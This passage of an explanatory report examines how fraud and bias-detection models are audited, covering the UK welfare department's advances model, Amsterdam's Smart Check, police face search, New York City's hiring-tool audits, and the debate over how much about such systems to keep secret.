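| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

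These rates are shares of all requests, while a false-positive rate is a share of honest requests only. The difference is small because fraud is fairly rare. If at most 7.5% of requests in each group are fraudulent, honest claimants aged 55 to 65 are still at least 2.6 times as likely to be referred as honest claimants aged 35 to 44.

The department treats a result as good if a group's referral rate and the share of its referrals that are correct are both higher or both lower than for other groups. When both are higher, the extra referrals appear to reflect more fraud in that group. The results for claimants under 35 met this standard, but honest claimants aged 16 to 24 still faced about one and a half times as many wrong referrals as those aged 35 to 44.

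The results for couples show a bigger weakness in this standard. The model referred couples slightly less often than single claimants, and those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be right. The department counted this as a good result because both rates were lower for couples. But if more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were right, couples were wrongly referred more often than single claimants, even though the model found only a fifth as much fraud among them.

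For claimants aged 45 and over, the model fails both the department's standard and Gaebler and Goel's combined test, because it referred them more often and was right less often. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model flagged older claimants on weaker evidence. The department concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

For non-UK nationals, the combined test is inconclusive. Referrals were about equally precise for both nationality groups, so the model passes the outcome test, but honest non-UK nationals were wrongly referred more than twice as often as honest UK nationals. Chouldechova described this conflict. The department says that fraudsters misstate their circumstances and may resemble honest members of a group. That could explain why the model refers more non-UK nationals, but the honest ones still bear the burden of wrong referrals.

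### The "2.9 times" figure

The department's main evidence that the model works is a comparison with a control sample. Staff review a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk and another of requests it rated high-risk. They do not see the scores or know which requests came from the model, so they cannot defer to it.

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective than this sample at finding fraudulent requests. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but a figure of 2.9 would be impossible if that meant equal numbers. High-risk requests would then make up half the sample, so the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests. The model could therefore do at most twice as well as the sample, even if no low-risk request were fraudulent.

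The phrase more plausibly means equal sampling fractions, such as 1% of the high-risk requests and 1% of the low-risk ones. Weighting the results afterwards would have the same effect. The sample then represents all the requests that the model scored, and 2.9 is the model's precision divided by the overall fraud rate. It follows that

recall = share of requests referred × 2.9

The department did not publish the share of requests the model referred, but the figure for the oldest claimants sets an upper limit. The model referred requests from people aged 66 or over 49.24 times as often as those from people aged 35 to 44. Since it cannot have referred more than 100% of the older group's requests, it referred at most 2.0% of the younger group's. People aged 55 to 65 had the next-highest rate, at no more than 5.7%. The oldest group made up 0.1% of the data, so the model referred less than 6% of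 all requests, and its recall was at most about 17%.

True recall is probably well below that limit, because most age groups had much lower referral rates than people aged 55 to 65. A model about three times as good as random selection can still miss at least five frauds in six, though other controls may catch some of them.

The model's precision is harder to estimate. The department estimates that fraud and error account for between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or up to 7.5%. If staff would also refuse at most 7.5% of requests, the model's precision is no more than about 22%, and staff would have gone on to pay at least three in four of the people it referred. But fraudulent requests may make up a different share of all requests than of the money paid, and the department gives no margin of error for the 2.9 figure.

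### What counts as a correct referral

In the audit, a referral counts as correct if a member of staff refused payment. This label can be wrong, because staff may refuse an honest person who cannot produce a document in time or approve a convincing fraudster.

If staff make these mistakes more often with one group, the outcome measure can hide a disparity. Suppose staff refuse 20% of the UK nationals whom the model refers, always correctly. They refuse 19.4% of the referred non-UK nationals, which gives the published ratio of 0.97, but these refusals include 5% of the honest claimants in that group. Only about 15% of the referred non-UK nationals would then be fraudsters, and the true ratio would be 0.76, outside the four-fifths range. Hiding the model's scores from staff does not prevent this, because staff can still see the claim. A second reviewer could re-examine a random sample of refusals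 from each group.

Age is the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the audit covers. Claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but the department uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant people responded, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. Nationality, living as a couple and reporting an illness are not protected characteristics in themselves, and the department warns against using them as stand-ins for race, marriage or disability. The department also could not test combinations of protected characteristics, because the audit covers only one.

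The 70% rule has a sensible purpose, since people who answer may differ from people who do not. But fraudsters who invent their details may be especially likely to skip optional questions. If so, the response rate could be higher among people whom the model referred but staff then paid, the group an auditor needs to count wrong referrals. The department could check this without asking claimants anything new. It could also publish the range of disparities possible given the missing answers, as Kallus and colleagues do for missing data on race.

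### The department's defence and its critics

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it. The department's strongest argument is that a person makes every decision. A refused claimant can apply for another advance, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim. When staff approve a request that the model referred, the median delay is one day. Checking everyone's evidence before payment would delay far more honest people.

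These are good reasons to think most wrong referrals do limited harm. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases take, and the department did not compare delays between groups. The figure also leaves out honest people whom staff wrongly refused. Even a one-day delay can matter to someone who needs a loan to pay for food or heating.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the model achieves enough to justify its use. Its researcher Caroline Selman told Trendall that the department had defended the model by citing the scale of fraud and the model's effectiveness, so low savings raise doubts about whether using it is proportionate. Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while treating this as an excuse. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also calls the model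 biased. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model profiled around a million people in one year.

Amnesty is right that missing data cannot prove that the model is fair. It is less clear that the model is untestable, because the department has not tried every method for estimating disparities from incomplete data. The Public Law Project's objection depends partly on figures the department released after the audit.

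### Savings, retraining and a second model

In a December 2025 letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior official put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (Schofield, 2025). That is around 2,300 rejections a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. According to Trendall, the department would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

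Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole prevented much more fraud indirectly. The department's estimate of fraud in advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. But these ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen over that period. The controls may also have deterred fraudsters, or fraudsters may have moved to other targets. Neither the direct savings nor the estimates can separate the model's contribution from that of the other controls.

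According to the letter, the department also has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Yet the 2.9 figure requires an estimate of the fraud rate in the control sample. If that sample represents all requests, its fraud rate directly measures how common fraud is, though perhaps imprecisely. Publishing that rate, the sample size and the number of referrals would let outsiders calculate precision and recall.

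The promised retraining should show whether the disparities can be reduced. In an official record from December 2025 that shares the audit's title, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says it retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The Public Law Project obtained an internal analysis from February 2024 that had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The released copy did not identify the groups affected, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether the gaps had been growing.

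Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" due that year would give details of the retraining. DWP's letter to the committee about this assessment, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), is dated 10 July, and the committee published it on 3 September. Better overall effectiveness would not by itself show that retraining had helped older claimants. The overall figure could rise from 2.9 to 4, for instance, because the model got better at detecting fraud among people under 35. To judge the disparities, readers need both ratios recalculated in the same way for each group.

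In August 2026 the IMA, a public body that monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the department showed it classified information, including during a site visit. The IMA was satisfied that the model does not use nationality, "or similar", as a risk factor, and that European citizens with protected rights were at no greater risk of disadvantage.

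The monitor had access to evidence that outsiders lack, but leaving nationality out of a model does not remove disparities by nationality, because other features can reveal a person's nationality. The published referral ratio of 2.27 shows that the model's results differed by nationality, whatever its inputs were. That ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so the ratio for European citizens alone could be higher or lower. The monitor's conclusion would be easier to assess if the department published the ratio for European citizens.

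The department has been reluctant to give further figures. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures, but replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). This statement is consistent with the audit only if a staff review before payment does not count as an investigation.

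A second model may soon affect more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing an AI model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all decisions. The model would serve Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks whether claimants receive the right amount. According to NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million.

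That is about £505 per review, so roughly 10,000 reviews save as much as the advances model saved directly in three years. Better selection by the second model could therefore save much more money. But its false positives may also do more harm, because a review can require a claimant to gather bank statements and other documents. Officials have said staff who do not run the department's models will oversee the bias checks, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. If the department also reviews some claims at random during the test, it can measure both missed errors and unequal burdens before it expands the model's use.

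### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from a welfare model before using it. The model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project, for which the city shared data and documents.

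The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers also chose a type of model that shows how much each feature contributes to a score. In testing, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, much as Alcarva did with loan applications, and the gap nearly disappeared in a new test.

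The city then tried the corrected model on real applications for three months in 2023. The model was again biased, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the project in November 2023.

This reversal may have come from a difference between the training data and the live applicants, without any manipulation. The training data came from cases that someone had already chosen to investigate, whereas the live model scored applicants in general. A correction that fits the investigated cases can be too strong for applicants in general. Suppose features linked to a migrant background inflate scores by five points in the investigated cases but by only two among new applicants. Subtracting five points would then leave new applicants with those features scored three points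 too low. If the city keeps flagging the same number of people, more of the wrong flags fall on applicants without those features.

Chance is another possible explanation, because a short pilot produces few wrong flags. For example, if a model wrongly flags 12% of 400 honest women and 8% of 400 honest men, the gap is just under two standard errors. A longer pilot could have shown whether the disparity was lasting or due to chance, but the city had little reason to run one for a model that did not outperform its staff.

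### Police face search

British police forces can search a national database of custody photographs for a face from an image such as a still from security footage. The software lists photographs whose similarity to the image exceeds a threshold, and a trained member of staff compares them with the image by eye. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

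Face search is easier to audit than welfare fraud, because testers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. They therefore have ground truth for every search. The main measure of false alarms is the false-positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate. NPL found very large differences at one of the lower thresholds it tested:

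| Person in the search image | False-positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The software would wrongly suggest someone in about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, compared with four of every 1,000 for Black men. The combined rate for Black people, 5.5%, hides that difference and depends on the mix of people in the test. These rates imply that about 54% of the test searches for Black people were for women. If 85% of real searches for Black people were for men, the combined rate would be about 1.8%, although the software would be no better for Black women.

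Raising the threshold reduces these errors but also loses correct matches. According to documents that the Guardian reported in December 2025, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after an NPL review in 2024 found more wrong suggestions for Black people, women and people aged 40 or under. They reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell the newspaper which threshold forces were using.

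That fall shows that the higher threshold had a large effect on police work, but not how many useful leads police lost, because the figures include both correct and incorrect matches. To find out, forces could rerun a random sample of old searches at both thresholds and check which of the lost matches were correct. They would need to do this for each group, since the same threshold can produce many false matches for one group and hardly any for another.

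The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought new software, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and would try it in early 2026. Such a finding is less reassuring if the test was small. NPL's 2023 tests of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, illustrate this problem. At a threshold of 0.6, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold or above, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

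With errors that rare, a test needs many faces to rule out a disparity. If testers check 1,000 people from one group and find no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 18 times the average rate of one in 6,000. At a site where cameras scan 50,000 members of that group, the average rate would produce about eight false matches, while a rate of 0.3% would produce 150.

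## Running a regular audit: timing, access and secrecy

Britain's welfare department found disparities far outside its own four-fifths range and kept using the model. An audit is more likely to change a system if the organisation decides in advance which results are acceptable and what it will do about those that aren't. The organisation also has to decide when to audit, who does the work and how much to publish.

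### One audit cycle

Before seeing any results, the auditor writes a plan that names the reference period, the model version and the rules in force. If customers can take six months to report fraud, the payment company's December audit should measure recall on payments from May. It can measure false-positive rates on payments from November, because reviewers clear false alarms quickly. The plan also matches each harm to a measure, such as false-positive rates for delayed payments and recall for victims the system fails to protect.

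Next, the organisation sets a limit for each measure, based on its own cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a bias threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. Fixing limits early also makes it harder to try several periods and groupings and report the most flattering result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call such selective reporting "discrimination-hacking" in *Auditing the Audits*.

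The auditor then draws random samples of unflagged and blocked cases, and calculates each rate with its uncertainty. These are invented results for the payment company:

| Measure | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | At least 75% | 70% (67% to 73%) | Fails |
| False-positive rate, over-65s relative to others | At most 1.25 | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.18) | Passes |
| False-positive rate, recent immigrants relative to others | At most 1.25 | 1.40 (0.97 to 2.03) | Inconclusive |

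A measure passes or fails only if its whole interval lies on one side of the limit. The result for immigrants is inconclusive because they made only 4,000 honest payments, which produced 28 false alarms. If the ratio stayed at 1.40, the company would need about 11 months of data to show that it exceeds 1.25. The company could get an answer sooner by running the current model on last year's payments, assuming that honest customers' habits have not changed much. The plan should include a rule for inconclusive results. Otherwise the company can treat them as passes, and measures for small groups will almost never fail.

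The organisation now decides whether to keep the system, adjust it, retrain it or suspend it. Raising the threshold suits a system with too many false alarms. Retraining makes more sense when the system is missing a new tactic, as the low recall here suggests. Suspension is right when the system does more harm than whatever would replace it. If nothing replaced this system, about 700 more frauds a month would get through.

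After any change, the auditor runs the old and new versions on the same past cases, then measures the new one again in live use. Amsterdam's corrected model passed a test on past cases but failed in live use. Each decision also needs a deadline. DWP's stated triggers for retraining its advances model include no figures or time limit. In 2025, more than a year after an internal analysis had found disparities, DWP was still promising to retrain the model.

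### Calendar schedules and triggers

An organisation can audit on fixed dates or whenever something happens that might change the results. Each approach has gaps:

| When the audit takes place | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Slow changes that nobody has noticed | Harm between audits |
| After a new fraud type appears | Tactics that investigators have recognised | Disguised fraud that nobody has reported |
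| After retraining | Gaps that the new model creates | Changes in honest customers' habits under an old model |
| After a threshold change | A change in who gets flagged | New hand-written rules, changes to other detectors, and reviewers' habits |

In the earlier example of disguised transfers, retraining led to 500 extra false alarms a month for one group. If the company retrained just after a yearly audit, it would wrongly flag about 6,000 more honest payments before the next one. Audits run only in response to triggers would have missed the growing gaps between men and women that Davis and colleagues found in unchanged hospital models.

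It is probably best to run a quick comparison of groups' false-positive rates before every release, and to run a full audit, with random samples, at least once a year. The quick check should compare each release with the last fully audited version. If it compares each release only with the one before, a 2% increase in the ratio between two groups' rates never looks alarming, but 12 such increases raise the ratio from 1.00 to 1.27.

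### New York City's yearly audits

New York City offers the best evidence on compulsory yearly audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Employers must publish a summary and notify candidates, or face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result.

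For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said they were not covered. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to.

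Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone sue them. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, according to the study, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. This is only their impression, but it is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results.

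Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. The two findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.80, a report with 30 independent ratios has about a 50% chance of including at least one that low.

The published ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and in one case the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not reveal anything about the tool.

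For tools that score candidates, the law's measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers may use a much higher cut-off. This measure would be useless for a fraud detector. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same median, but one group's scores are spread 25% more widely. Half of each group scores above the median, but a threshold that flags 0.62% of the group with the wider spread flags only 0.09% of the other.

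The audits did not reliably happen every year either. Gerchick and colleagues found newer versions of only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the newer versions appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

The city did little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, which called enforcement "ineffective". The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline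 never reached the agency.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the agency had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and was paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could lead to more published audits, but without a minimum ratio or a duty to act, an employer could still publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

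### Who does the audit

Four kinds of auditor have different access and different incentives:

| Auditor | What they can usually see | What they gain from a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The model, the cases and rejected versions | Approval from managers, and less work for colleagues |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the client and its software supplier provide | A better chance of further business |
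| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | No follow-up work, and no questions about past supervision |
| Outside researcher | Published figures, and any tests they can run themselves | Little, since a fault usually attracts more attention |

Internal teams know the most about a system, but they also face the most pressure. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared its validations. SR 26-2 therefore calls for reviewers who are independent and have enough standing to get a model changed.

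*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people involved in New York's audits. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. Suppliers resisted sharing data because they worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and the law did not require them to cooperate. One auditor said it would be very easy to choose rows of data that "would give stellar results." One client had no data on gender, so it assumed an even split.

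The interviewees disagreed about how closely auditors should work with their clients. Some thought that anyone who advises a client on fixing a tool should not also grade it. American law already bars financial auditors from providing many other services to the clients they audit. Other interviewees said that working closely with clients had improved the data and therefore the audit. An organisation can get both independence and better data by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to judge the results. A regulator could also choose the second firm, so that the firm's future work does not depend on pleasing the client.

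Hired auditors may also examine too little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's law does not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. At Barcelona's employment agency, *Applied and Filtered* found five disparities that a check of overall hiring rates would have missed, including a shortlisting ratio of 0.758 for full-time jobs. A similarly broad audit of a fraud system would cover reviewers' decisions and account closures as well as the model's flags.

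### When the aim is wrong

A system can pass an audit while accurately predicting the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs rather than their medical needs. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

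This health software could have passed an audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs. A welfare model trained on staff refusals could have a similar fault. It may learn to identify people who cannot produce documents quickly, and an audit that treats every refusal as correct would count those predictions as accurate. Researchers discovered the health software's fault by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses, so an auditor can detect some cases where a system predicts the wrong thing by checking it against a second, independent outcome.

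Error rates cannot settle other objections to an aim. For example, an agency could use the same records to find people who receive too little benefit instead of people who receive too much. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to state who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest the decision. Auditors have no mandate to set policy, but they can report who chose the aim and what alternatives were considered, so that legislators and the public can challenge the choice.

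### The dispute over secrecy

Challenging a system requires information about it, which agencies often refuse to publish. DWP withholds 17 fields from its transparency record for the advances model, under an exemption for information whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld fields include the model's name and version, how often the department uses it, and nearly everything about its training data. According to Trendall, the department believes that these details could help people defraud it.

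The general argument for secrecy is serious. Publishing how a system works informs every manipulator at once, including those who would never have worked it out themselves. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammers, for example, completely defeated an ordinary filter once they knew how it worked. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) quotes some writers who argue that helping criminals might do more harm than leaving unfair discrimination on a platform undetected.

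Critics reply that secrecy also protects systems from challenge. A claimant can appeal against a refused advance in the usual way, but has no separate way to challenge the model's part in the refusal. Staff do not know which cases the model referred, so they presumably cannot tell a refused claimant whether theirs was one of them.

Nobody can formally appeal the redactions in the record. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". An outsider could request the same information under freedom-of-information law and challenge a refusal, but would have to do that work themselves.

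### Which disclosures help manipulators

Cofone and Strandburg suggest judging the risk by three things: how loosely the system's features are tied to what it is trying to detect, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. An honest person who uses published criteria to correct a mistake makes the system more accurate. Applied to fraud detection, the test gives different answers for different disclosures:

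| Disclosure | Value to a manipulator | Value to a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | High, because they can test disguises in private | High, because they can check how it treats different people |
| List of features | High for details that are cheap to fake, low for a long account history | Shows possible stand-ins for race or disability |
| Threshold | High for a simple rule, low for a score that outsiders cannot calculate | Helps to explain changes in who gets flagged |
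| Recall by fraud type | Fairly high, because it shows what gets through | Shows where the system fails |
| False-positive rates by group | Usually low, unless posing as a member of another group is easy | Shows who bears the errors |
| Model version, amount of data and audit dates | Almost none | Shows whether the audit is up to date |

The value of secrecy also depends on whether manipulators can see the system's decisions. If a shop instantly declines payments above a secret limit between £5,000 and £15,000, a fraudster who keeps halving the range can find the limit to within £100 in about seven attempts. A money launderer gets no such feedback, because banks do not reveal when they report a customer. Keeping the threshold secret therefore protects a money-laundering rule much better than a payment rule.

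By this test, the British department's choices about what to withhold are hard to defend. It published figures showing that the model referred claimants who reported an illness 0.37 times as often as those who did not. The ratio does not prove that claiming an illness lowers a score, but it might help a fraudster inventing a claim more than the model's version number or the amount of training data, both of which the department withheld. Publishing the ratio was still right, because it lets outsiders see which groups the model refers more often. But if the ratio was safe enough to publish, several of the 17 redactions need a better explanation.

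Cofone and Strandburg conclude that agencies and companies exaggerate the threat of gaming. Their argument applies less well to fraud than to hiring or lending, because it assumes that people can rarely falsify the data directly and must change their real behaviour instead. Someone who applies with an invented identity can choose almost every detail. This strengthens the case for hiding a fraud model's features, but it does not justify hiding the model's error rates.

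Cofone and Strandburg argue in a later article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), that decision-makers have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or poor work, so nobody should accept their claims at face value. They propose that large disparities between groups should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the organisation could rebut with evidence. Under that rule, the department would have to justify each redaction because the welfare audit showed disparities by age. But an organisation that never measured its disparities would never trigger the presumption, so the law would have to require the measurements first.

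### Between full publication and secrecy

Confidential access lets an auditor examine everything without publishing it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend considering a system that lets auditors run any test through a secure connection without seeing the model's internal settings. The public then has to trust the auditor, so this works best if someone other than the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor should also publish the tests and results, not just a verdict. When Britain's IMA cleared the advances model after seeing classified evidence, outsiders had no figures to check its conclusion against.

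Delayed publication suits features and thresholds that soon go out of date. An organisation could publish a model's details a year after replacing it, which would let researchers check old decisions. The delay offers little protection if the new model uses the same features, and the details would come too late for someone who needs to appeal now. The organisation could instead give that person the main reasons for its decision, unless the law forbids it.

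Publishing an audit's results but not the detector's features gives the public most of what it needs to judge accuracy and fairness. The results should include the number of cases and flags, error rates by group with uncertainty intervals, the amount of missing data and the dates of any changes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures, covering what the audit compared, how much of a difference could be noise, how the organisation obtained its labels and who bears the burden. In the cases the paper examined, none of these disclosures required extra data, because the auditors had already calculated the missing figures. A regulator should also keep every report in a public archive, so that earlier reports remain available after a new audit.
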